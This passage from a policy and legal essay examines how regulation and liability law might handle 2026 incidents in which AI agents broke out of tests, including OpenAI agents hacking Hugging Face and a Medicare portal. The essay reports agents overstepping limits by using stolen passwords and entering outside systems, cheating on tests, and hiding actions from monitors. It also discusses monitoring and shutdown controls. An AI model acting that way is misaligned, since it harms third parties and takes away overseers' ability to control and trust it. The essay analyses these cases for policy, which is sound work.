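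They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to check whether the reviewer catches them. In the earlier example, a reviewer who read one change in four and caught 90 per cent of the harmful ones he read would find about 9 of 40 planted errors (40 × 0.25 × 0.9). His employer would learn that he was missing more than three quarters of them, which nobody could tell from his approvals. The estimate is less reliable the more the planted errors differ from real ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such checks are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge staff. Other suggestions, such as compulsory breaks and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work, avoid most of this problem but cost money.

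Human approval is useful only if the person approving really decides, so it depends on the assumption that a person chooses the action. If that assumption becomes less true with every month of successful use, approval is least reliable for the agents that people trust most.

### Capability thresholds and the EU's Code of Practice

Regulators can also require organisations to take precautions regardless of who causes a harm. For example, a capability threshold requires certain safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would take this approach by basing duties on what a system can do, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Companies that train the most capable models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review.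 Companies that only use other firms' AI tools would have the lightest duties.

A capability threshold doesn't depend on anyone having a harmful aim, because a model that can break into a bank is dangerous whether a criminal uses it or it acts alone. But the threshold measures only what a model can do, not what it tends to do. Two models could cross the same hacking threshold and still behave as differently as Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did in AISI's July tests.

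Thresholds that apply at release also come too late to prevent some harm. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, would have the National Security Agency review powerful models for cyber and weapons capabilities. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to submit a model before first releasing it or before deploying a substantially changed version. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, so a review at that stage would have come after the attack.

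The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, treats cyber offence and loss of control as separate risks. Under cyber offence, a developer considers how its model could enable large-scale attacks, for example by making them easier for criminals. Under loss of control, it considers whether people could become unable to direct, change or shut down the model. A developer that considered only cyber offence could conclude that an internal test with trusted staff posed almost no risk. By assessing loss of control as well, it also considers harm that could occur when nobody has bad intentions.

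The Hugging Face attack counts as both misuse and loss of control, since it was a cyberattack by agents that had escaped their developer's control. Treating the two risks separately is still useful because they need different remedies, customer screening for misuse and containment for loss of control. But the team responsible for each risk might assume the other team is handling a case like this.

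Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act itself contains relatively little on malicious misuse, but that the Code requires extensive measures against it. They worry that relying on standards and codes gives companies a lot of discretion and could weaken the limits on agents. They also argue that the Act divides duties among the model's developer, the firm that builds a system on it and the deployer, and that agents make it harder for each to know what the others know. This matters most for harm that no single actor causes, because each party could meet its own duties without anyone examining how the parts combine.

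### Audits and investigations

An outside auditor can find weaknesses that a company has missed or ignored. The FRONTIER Act would require security audits by independent auditors that the Commerce Department accredits (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, has been revising it. The new version would add audit requirements for companies whose AI systems help build new models with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). This would extend audits to some of companies' internal work, where several of the 2026 incidents began.

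Audits require leverage over the organisation, but they do not depend on who would cause the harm. Their findings can still go out of date, because auditors examine a company only on certain dates and it may later introduce a new model or relax a permission.

After an incident, investigators can look for deeper causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks they need the models involved, complete records of the agents' actions, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data. Ideally, they could also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed. A full investigation would go well beyond the six days that outside investigators spent at OpenAI, and METR acknowledges that it could take weeks or months.

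Congress is considering the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a permanent board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent a repeat. ExecutiveGov reports that the board could not enforce its recommendations and that nobody would face liability based on its findings. The protection from liability should make staff more willing to talk, which helps when many small decisions contributed to the harm. However, companies could ignore the recommendations.

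### OpenAI's late notice to Australia

The Medicare breach shows why incident reporting matters more when no attacker is involved. Victims usually find an intrusion themselves and then try to trace its source. Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, instead learned of the break-in from OpenAI, the company responsible, which had to work out whose system had been breached.

Information Age reconstructed the sequence from emails and text messages that the government released in November. The agent got into the portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, and on 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia's public tip-off address. Staff first saw the email the next afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. The Prime Minister's office and the main cybersecurity and AI safety officials heard about the incident nine days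 after OpenAI sent the email.

The delay totaled about 92 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it, and the Australian government took 9 to pass the message on. A rule requiring companies to report within 15 days of discovery would have saved about 14 days. Even an immediate report on 12 August would have left a delay of 63 days. Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew there was anything to report, so a reporting deadline has to be combined with a duty to look for breaches.

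A reporting deadline that starts at discovery could discourage companies from looking for problems. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Australian government expects to give companies that report in time some protection from penalties, which would reduce this disincentive.

OpenAI has accepted much of the criticism. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and said that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He said OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately, is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and would support mandatory reporting.

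Australia does not have such a rule yet. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the breach. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Accepting the recommendations creates no new duty and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* reports that the government is also considering whether to require safety controls at every stage of a model's development. That would cover internal tests, unlike a rule limited to released products. The review separately raised possible criminal penalties.

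### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the most prominent American proposal for dealing with runaway AI systems, would probably not have applied to the incident its sponsors cited, the Hugging Face attack. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the attack. A draft dated 13 July sets out how the bill would work.

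The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. They would have to be able to shut the system down, cut off users and suspend individual accounts, and to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown. A company could appeal, but would have to obey in the meantime. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order.

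Covered incidents include the following:

- an AI system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- it pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

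None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Tom's Hardware concluded that an event identical to the Hugging Face attack would not appear to trigger the emergency powers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and OpenAI had not released the model that most of the agents used.

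A lawyer could counter that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents left the test environment, because the draft defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment". But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the draft doesn't define. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that the exclusion ends when an agent affects anyone outside the test.

The reference to goals creates another gap. In most of the 2026 incidents, people had set the goal and the agent chose harmful means. The accountant's agent was still trying to reconcile invoices when it used her colleague's password. It is unclear whether that counts as pursuing an unintended goal, though the draft gives examples that come closer, such as a system that changes its safety restrictions without permission.

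A shutdown order could do damage if hospitals or power companies relied on the system. The draft therefore asks the department to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June showed that a restriction on some users can easily cut off all of them.

On 26 November the bill, now H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu, who was about to join the House Democratic leadership, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January 2027. If it fails, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any AI laws uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The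 New Congress*, 2026).

### Whether rules for agents divert effort from criminals

Rules for autonomous agents could take staff and money away from work against criminals and hostile states. The harm recorded so far gives this concern some weight. People directed the espionage campaign against more than 30 organisations and the PaperCut attacks that affected 395. By contrast, AISI found no real-world harm from its agents' unsanctioned actions, and Australia's prime minister called the privacy consequences of the Medicare breach minor.

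Supporters of such rules can reply that many of the same safeguards deal with both misuse and accidents. When a company limits its agents' permissions, it makes them less useful to anyone who hijacks them. The AI Kill Switch Act would also require companies to be able to suspend accounts that risk breaking the law. Legislators are still addressing misuse too, since the American AI Security Act concerns how models could help attackers. Criminals can also learn from accidents, and OpenAI expects them to copy what its agents did.

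The reply is weaker where safeguards don't overlap. Root-cause investigations of an AI agent's training do little against a spy, and customer screening does little against an AI agent in a laboratory. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would take on work under both the AI INSIGHT Act and the ROOT CAUSE Act, while Gottheimer is already urging Congress to make sure it has enough staff and money for its existing job. It would make sense to spend first on permissions, monitoring and incident reporting, which help against both criminals and agents. What is left would then be divided between measures that address only one of the two, and the number of agent runs is a reason to expect the balance to shift towards agents over time.

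The table below compares the safeguards under the three views. "None" means that a safeguard works without any of the five assumptions.

| Safeguard | Assumptions it needs | A person is behind the harm | An AI agent is the threat actor | No single actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and account bans | Aim, leverage, some attribution | Help, unless the attacker finds another provider or runs his own model | No effect when the user is honest | Little effect |
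| Usage policies | Choice | Deter some users and justify bans | No effect on steps the agent chooses | Little effect |
| Restricted access to capabilities | Uplift, leverage | Helps if attackers can't get the capability elsewhere | Doesn't cover the developer's own use | Little effect |
| Refusal training | Aim, visible in the request | Helps when the request looks harmful | Helps only if training covers the agent's own steps | Misses harm from requests that look innocent |
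| Classifiers that judge actions | None | Help | Probably help, but the testers had switched them off in the main incidents | Miss harm made up of steps that each look harmless |
| Permissions and isolation | None | Help if he hijacks someone else's agent or attacks a well-protected victim | Help as long as the limits hold | Help, unless people gradually relax them |
| Monitoring and shutdown | Leverage, over the agent instead of the person | Help if the provider can see his use | Help if someone notices in time | Help if someone watches the whole system |
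| Human approval | Choice, leverage | No help if the attacker is the one approving | Helps for a few important decisions | Weakens as trust grows |
| Capability thresholds | None | Help | Cover what a model can do but not what it tends to do | Little effect |
| Audits and investigations | Leverage, over the organisation | Find weak misuse controls | Find weak containment and causes in training | Useful if they cover how the parts fit together |
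| Incident reporting | Attribution to a developer or deployer | Warns other possible victims | Often the only way a victim finds out | Reveals patterns across organisations |

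## Who is answerable in law when no person intended the act

Guilt under computer-crime law depends on what a defendant knew and intended, so the law works best when the human-actor model fits the case. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. A prosecutor would have little trouble applying this to the payroll fraudster, who intended to get into the account and knew he had no right to.

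Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, explain that nobody can sue or charge an AI agent because the law treats AI systems as property, which has no rights or duties. A claimant or prosecutor therefore needs a legal basis for holding a person or company answerable for the agent's act.

### Where the hacking statute stalls

The attack on Hugging Face meets most of the statute's conditions, because the agents got into another company's computers without authorisation and took files. But the statute also requires that the access be made "intentionally". OpenAI's staff intended the agents to break into practice programs, and had told them to use only one specified flaw in each. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted them to enter Hugging Face's computers. A company can commit a crime only through its people, so if no employee intended the access, OpenAI didn't either.

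Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, makes this argument in the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* He thinks it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say any of the companies were trying to hack anyone, and he expects prosecutors to find it hard to attribute an agent's intention to the company that runs it. On the thin account of intent described earlier, the agents did intend the break-in, and some of them wrote that it was out of scope. But the statute requires evidence about a person rather than about the agents.

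Some parts of the Act require less fault, but they still apply only if a person intentionally entered a computer without authorisation. One part punishes that person for recklessly damaging the computer, and another covers damage even if he wasn't reckless. Victims who lose at least 5,000 dollars can sue under the Act, but they must also prove the intentional entry.

If prosecutors can't charge the company, they may turn to the individual most directly involved. After the Uber crash of 2018, they found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Mukherjee and Chang warn that blame can fall on whoever was closest to the system, however little control that person had. The Hugging Face attack had no obvious equivalent of the driver, since no one was supervising each agent.

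### Acting through someone innocent

Suppose a man gives a nurse a syringe of poison and tells her it is medicine. She injects the patient, who dies. The law treats the man as the killer, although the nurse gave the injection, because he used an innocent person to carry out his plan. Lawyers call this innocent agency. American federal law applies this rule to anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if he did it himself.

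This doctrine deals well with criminals who delegate. If the fraudster tells an agent to get money out of a firm and then leaves it unsupervised, he has still caused the theft, even if the agent chose the victims and used a method he had never heard of. The attacker "knaithe" could hardly defend himself by saying that the agent changed targets, at least if he had told it to break into whatever it could.

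The doctrine of innocent agency doesn't help with Hugging Face. It attributes an act to a person who had the guilty mind but didn't perform the act, whereas in the OpenAI case the act is well documented and the guilty mind is missing. The doctrine therefore extends the human-actor model to AI agents but still assumes that a person intended the act.

Harder cases fall in between. A manager might tell an agent to find out a rival's prices by any means and not to report how it did so. American courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only if the person believed there was a high probability of wrongdoing and took steps to avoid learning of it. The instruction not to report would be useful evidence of both. An instruction merely to be persistent, like the one Irregular gave its managing agent, would be much weaker evidence.

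### Recklessness

Some crimes require only recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk), not intent. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that this would be enough to convict an AI company. He says in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that the company would have to be "substantially certain the crime would occur and build or prompt the system anyway". This test is stricter than the usual definition of recklessness and closer to what lawyers call knowledge. OpenAI would almost certainly escape conviction under it, though the outcome is less clear under the usual definition.

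The best evidence for recklessness is the restart that OpenAI approved in July, after its agents had broken into one of its own systems. OpenAI could point in its defence to the repairs it made before the restart. A prosecutor would also have to show that someone who approved the restart was aware of the remaining danger. The staff who had seen agents exchanging messages in May were not necessarily the ones who approved it.

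Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, is less doubtful than Calo. In the Los Angeles Times article that quotes Raj, he says the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests agents recklessly, and might want to make an example of such a company if the damage were substantial. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act fits such cases poorly because it requires someone to have intended the entry.

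### Negligence and what a company could foresee

Civil liability is easier to establish, because a victim who sues for negligence doesn't have to prove what anyone intended or knew. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, says that a negligence claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury that the law recognises, and a causal link between the failure and the injury.

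American courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. A judge, Learned Hand, put this as a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the reduction in the chance of harm, and L is the size of the loss. (Hand wrote of the whole chance of harm, but a precaution may remove only part of it.)

Suppose that blocking every address outside a practice network would cost a developer 100,000 dollars in work and delay, and would cut the chance of a break-in during the test from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. If a break-in would cost outsiders 2 million dollars, the block would prevent 0.09 × 2,000,000 = 180,000 dollars of expected harm, so the developer should have installed it. But if the developer could reasonably have believed that the block would cut the chance only from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent,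 it would have prevented 18,000 dollars of expected harm, and leaving it out would not have been negligent.

The result therefore depends on what the developer should have foreseen. A court would normally ask whether this general kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether OpenAI could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular. This makes negligence easier to establish than security analysts' difficulty in predicting the target might suggest.

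Calo thinks a company could have relied on the lack of precedent in the first such case, but later defendants won't be able to. He says proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar break-ins since July.

Two obstacles remain. The first is that courts would have to work out how much isolation and monitoring is reasonable. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, says judges and juries can apply a standard of care from product design, but that "it's all a bit unwritten" for an agent that escapes from a test. The second is that many American courts limit negligence claims by strangers who have lost only money, and a company that spent a month replacing passwords and checking its servers may have no other injury.

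Negligence law can handle many cases in which several people contributed to a harm. If three safeguards fail and any one of them would have prevented the harm had it worked, each failure is a cause, and everyone who was careless can be liable for part of the damages. Negligence law is much harder to apply when no single decision made a difference, as when a thousand investors' agents all sell the same stock. It also leaves the victim without compensation if everyone was reasonably careful.

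### An employer's liability for employees

An employer has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit within the scope of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. This rule would suit the Hugging Face case because Hugging Face wouldn't have to show that OpenAI was careless. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, points out that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently, "at least for now".

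An employee is a person, but an influential summary of American agency law, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The law firm thinks this counts against companies, because they can't claim that the software was acting for its own purposes. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer, and held the airline to what the chatbot had told a customer.

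Calling an agent an instrument also protects the company. The owner of a ladder isn't liable every time someone falls off it, and the victim usually has to show that the owner was careless or the ladder defective. When the law refuses to treat the agent as an employee, the company loses an excuse, but the victim loses the rule that would have made the company pay without proof of fault. Air Canada's case was simpler because the airline had put the chatbot on its website to speak to its customers, whereas OpenAI hadn't appointed its agents to deal with Hugging Face.

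Even if courts accepted the comparison, they would have to decide what counts as an agent's scope of work. An employer is liable when a delivery driver speeds against orders and crashes, because the driver is still doing his job, but not when the driver leaves his route to rob a shop. The agents were trying to do well on a test that OpenAI had given them, which makes them look like the speeding driver. But they were cheating to get a score that would have been worthless to OpenAI, so its lawyers could argue that they were more like the robber.

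### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. American courts already apply this rule to a few activities, such as blasting with explosives. An activity usually qualifies if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compares an AI developer to someone who owns a tiger and doesn't lock its cage. Under the law, the owner of a wild animal generally has to pay if it escapes and injures someone, even if the cage had a good lock. The law is therefore stricter than the comparison, which suggests that the owner's mistake was not locking the cage.

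Running a hacking test partly meets the legal standard for dangerous activities, because the practice is uncommon and the events of 2026 suggest that reasonable care may not remove the risk. The requirement of physical harm is harder to meet, because Hugging Face lost data and time. The case would be much stronger if an agent had shut down a hospital. A court could extend the doctrine to other kinds of harm, but a legislature is more likely to do so.

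Tokson describes one camp that wants AI companies to be strictly liable when an agent breaks out and another that prefers a negligence standard. Weil argues for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

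The earlier example shows where the two camps disagree. Even after the developer installs the block, each test has a 1 per cent chance of causing a 2-million-dollar break-in, so running 100 tests a year causes one break-in a year on average. Under negligence, the victims bear that loss, and the developer has no financial reason to run fewer tests. Under strict liability, the developer pays, so it will run a test only if the results are worth at least 20,000 dollars more than the test costs to run.

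Critics can object that developers might respond by testing less, and then release dangerous models without knowing it. The objection is weaker if strict liability also covers harm after release, because a developer that skips a test then pays for any harm from dangers it missed. Even then, a small company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. The panel that Keith describes discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on liability for nuclear accidents.

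The table shows whom each route would reach, assuming that the agent itself picked the victim.

| Route | A criminal who sets the agent a harmful goal | A company that tests carelessly | A company that tests carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Yes, with innocent agency if the agent did all the work | No, unless someone intended the entry | No |
| Criminal recklessness | Not needed | Only if someone knew of the risk and a suitable statute exists | No |
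| Negligence | Not needed | Yes, if this kind of harm was foreseeable and the loss is one the court recognises | No |
| Employer's liability | Not as the law stands | Not as the law stands | Not as the law stands, though it would be if courts treated agents as employees |
| Strict liability | Not needed | Only if courts or legislators extend it | Only if courts or legislators extend it |

### Objective standards for agents without intentions

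In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose that the law stop looking for an AI system's state of mind. They note that many legal rules depend on intention, including parts of criminal law, copyright and defamation. If AI programs have no intentions, a company could escape these rules by having a program do what its employees used to do.

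Ayres and Balkin propose judging the program's behaviour by objective standards, which the law already uses for people in many situations. A court may presume that someone intends the foreseeable consequences of his acts, or may ask only whether he took reasonable care. They regard the people and organisations that design, deploy and use AI, rather than the programs, as the real parties, so holding a program to a standard means requiring those people and organisations to reduce its risks to a reasonable level.

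In the Hugging Face case, a court following this approach could ask whether entering a stranger's computers with stolen passwords is acceptable conduct, which it plainly isn't, and whether OpenAI had done enough to prevent it. The court wouldn't need to decide what the agents wanted or whether anyone at OpenAI wanted the same.

The proposal's main limitation concerns the second question, the familiar one about negligence. Ayres and Balkin count both reasonable care and strict liability as objective standards, so their general principle doesn't settle the dispute between Tokson's two camps. Criminal lawyers will also object to extending the principle to prison sentences. The law ordinarily makes a careless company pay for damage, but most people think a criminal conviction should require some fault in the person convicted.

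Mukherjee and Chang would still look for human fault but use the agent's behaviour as evidence. They suggest that a court examine how strongly a system pursued a goal, how well it could predict consequences, and what safety features it had, as proxies for intent, foresight and care. The court would then map how the developer, the deployer, the user and any other AI systems influenced one another, and divide responsibility among the people and companies.

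In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several others, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents. The user gave a general and lawful instruction, didn't know about the copying and couldn't supervise it. The developer can say that it built a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. A map of who influenced what would help a court, but it might accurately show that each person behaved reasonably, and the court would still need a rule about who pays.

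### Legal duties for the agent itself

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, proposes that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, about as broad as the duties people have, and that developers design agents to obey them. The agents would have no rights, so they wouldn't become legal persons. O'Keefe and his co-authors are especially worried about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to whoever controls them and will break the law for that person.

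The proposal would give AI agents a legal duty to obey the law and require developers to design them to do so, and each part depends on the other. A developer can train an agent to refuse illegal acts, but under present law an agent that reasoned carefully could conclude that hacking statutes apply only to persons and so not to it. A legal duty would close that gap. The design requirement would give the duty some practical effect, because an agent that punishment does not deter will obey the law only if its developer built it to. Governments could check before deployment whether an agent obeys the law, particularly if it would exercise state power.

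An agent built this way should have stopped before it used the Hugging Face passwords, even if the test's instructions didn't mention outsiders, as they didn't at AISI. The duty also applies when no person intended anything, and it applies before the harm rather than after it.

One objection is that an agent can't pay a fine or go to prison. Roman law dealt with a similar problem with slaves, who weren't legal persons but some of whom managed a fund called a *peculium*. Mukherjee and Chang explain that a master was fully liable for dealings he had ordered, and otherwise liable only up to the fund's value. A legislature could likewise require a deposit or insurance for each agent. O'Keefe and his co-authors can also reply that their main aim is to change how developers build agents, not to punish the agents.

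A more serious objection seems to be that developers may not be able to build such agents reliably. OpenAI's agents had an instruction that ruled out other approaches, and many looked for ways around it. A legal duty might work no better, unless training on the law changes behaviour more deeply. Anthropic found that explanations of ethical reasons work better than examples alone, which gives some hope, but the finding concerned different behaviour.

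Agents would also have to interpret the law. Lawyers often disagree about whether someone has authorisation to enter a computer, as Anthropic's quarrel with Cathedral shows. An agent that refused in every doubtful case would be little use for legitimate security work, but one that resolved doubts in its user's favour would give little protection. Laws that depend on intent would also need adapting for agents, perhaps with something like the thin account. A company might try to use the agent's duty as an excuse, but legislators could prevent this by stating that the agent's duties don't replace those of its developer and user.

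### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

Hugging Face has decided not to sue, but a non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST doesn't claim to have been hacked. It wants a court to forbid OpenAI's technology from entering other people's systems without authorisation. According to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, LASST bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it spent dealing with the incident. A court could decide that this doesn't give LASST the right to sue and dismiss the case without considering who is answerable for an agent.

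LASST relies on California's hacking law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to. It also cites section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2026. Under that section, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a company that developed or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

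This provision seems to be the clearest rule so far against the defence that "the AI did it", but it may not win the case. Even without that defence available to OpenAI, LASST still has to show that the company acted "knowingly", and OpenAI could argue, without blaming the agents, that it didn't know. The provision should be more useful in a negligence case, where knowledge isn't required. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

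California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November with claims that depend less on intent. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about safety and letting agents into others' systems. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. This second claim concerns the testing and its effects, and Bonta argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

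The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 of those cases each counted as one violation per named defendant, the two defendants would owe a total of 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, though a court might count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, which probably matters more to the company than the penalty.

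Bonta calls the attack "the predictable result" of OpenAI's culture and, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, cites nearly a decade of the company's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. But a warning that criminals might use AI to attack others doesn't show that OpenAI foresaw an attack by its own agents. The internal break-in in June is much better evidence that it did.

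OpenAI replies that Bonta is singling it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That argument could help OpenAI, because courts consider what similar companies do when they decide what is reasonable. It could also hurt, because OpenAI would find it hard to argue that a problem every major lab had identified was unforeseeable. No court had ruled on the claims when the state filed them. Florida's attorney general has sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and, according to Dickinson Wright, wants a ban on developing new models without safety measures approved by a third party.

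### The executive order and the bills in Congress

The White House has mostly relied on existing law. The Los Angeles Times reports that an executive order cites the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to access computers illegally or to further other crimes. The order targets users with criminal purposes, so it follows the human-actor model. An executive order can't change what the statute requires prosecutors to prove.

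When senators asked about the break-ins, FBI director Kash Patel similarly said that the bureau should go after people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Under that policy, the bureau would not investigate an accident in a test. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that existing liability law would work better than new rules, but the legal experts Eastland cites doubt that it is strong enough, and there are few precedents.

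The AI Agent Accountability Act would change the statute itself. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced it on 1 October 2026. (Senator Mark Warner's similarly named AI AGENT Act, described by Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), is a different bill.) MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* sets out its two main tests:

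- An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
- A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and didn't put reasonable safeguards in place.

The important change for operators is that they would only have to know they were running the agent, whereas current law requires them to intend the break-in. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports Hawley as saying that users would be liable when they deploy agents recklessly. Its wording leaves it unclear whether the agent or the operator has to be reckless, but the operator makes more sense for a law about people.

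The developer's test would remove the obstacle in a case like Hugging Face, though the bill couldn't be used to prosecute the July attack because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking skill, so it could hardly deny having reason to know they could hack. The developer of any leading model now has reason to know that its model can hack, so the only real test would be whether its safeguards were reasonable. Murphy says that executives could face prison, and imprisoning people for what they merely had reason to know would be close to punishing negligence. The panellists in Keith's report warned against assuming that a developer has criminal intent just because its agent broke the law.

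Like the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it this session. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold the next Senate by 56 seats to 44, so Murphy will be in the majority and Hawley in the minority. Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI rules. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Lori Trahan has proposed a House bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

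### Contracts that make the customer pay

While legislators consider making AI companies liable, some companies are using contracts to shift liability to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports that some American banks are similarly placing responsibility on customers who let outside AI agents into their accounts. Treasury nominee Rebekah Jurata declined to tell senators who should be responsible if such an agent made an unauthorised transfer.

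A contract binds only those who agree to it. If the accountant's agent uses an old password to enter a supplier's system and deletes its records, the supplier never accepted the provider's terms and can still sue the provider as well as the accountant's firm. The terms may determine which of the two finally pays. If they require the firm to reimburse the provider, the provider can pass on the whole bill, but if the firm can't pay, the provider has to cover the cost itself.

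Such terms make some sense for permissions, since the firm decided what the agent could open. They make much less sense for the agent's tendency to use a password it happens to find, because only the developer can change that tendency through training. A provider that never pays for the harm it causes has less reason to correct it. The AI LEAD Act, a product-liability bill that Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in 2025, would make some such clauses unenforceable, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

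None of these clauses would have mattered to Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and there was no customer who could be made to pay.
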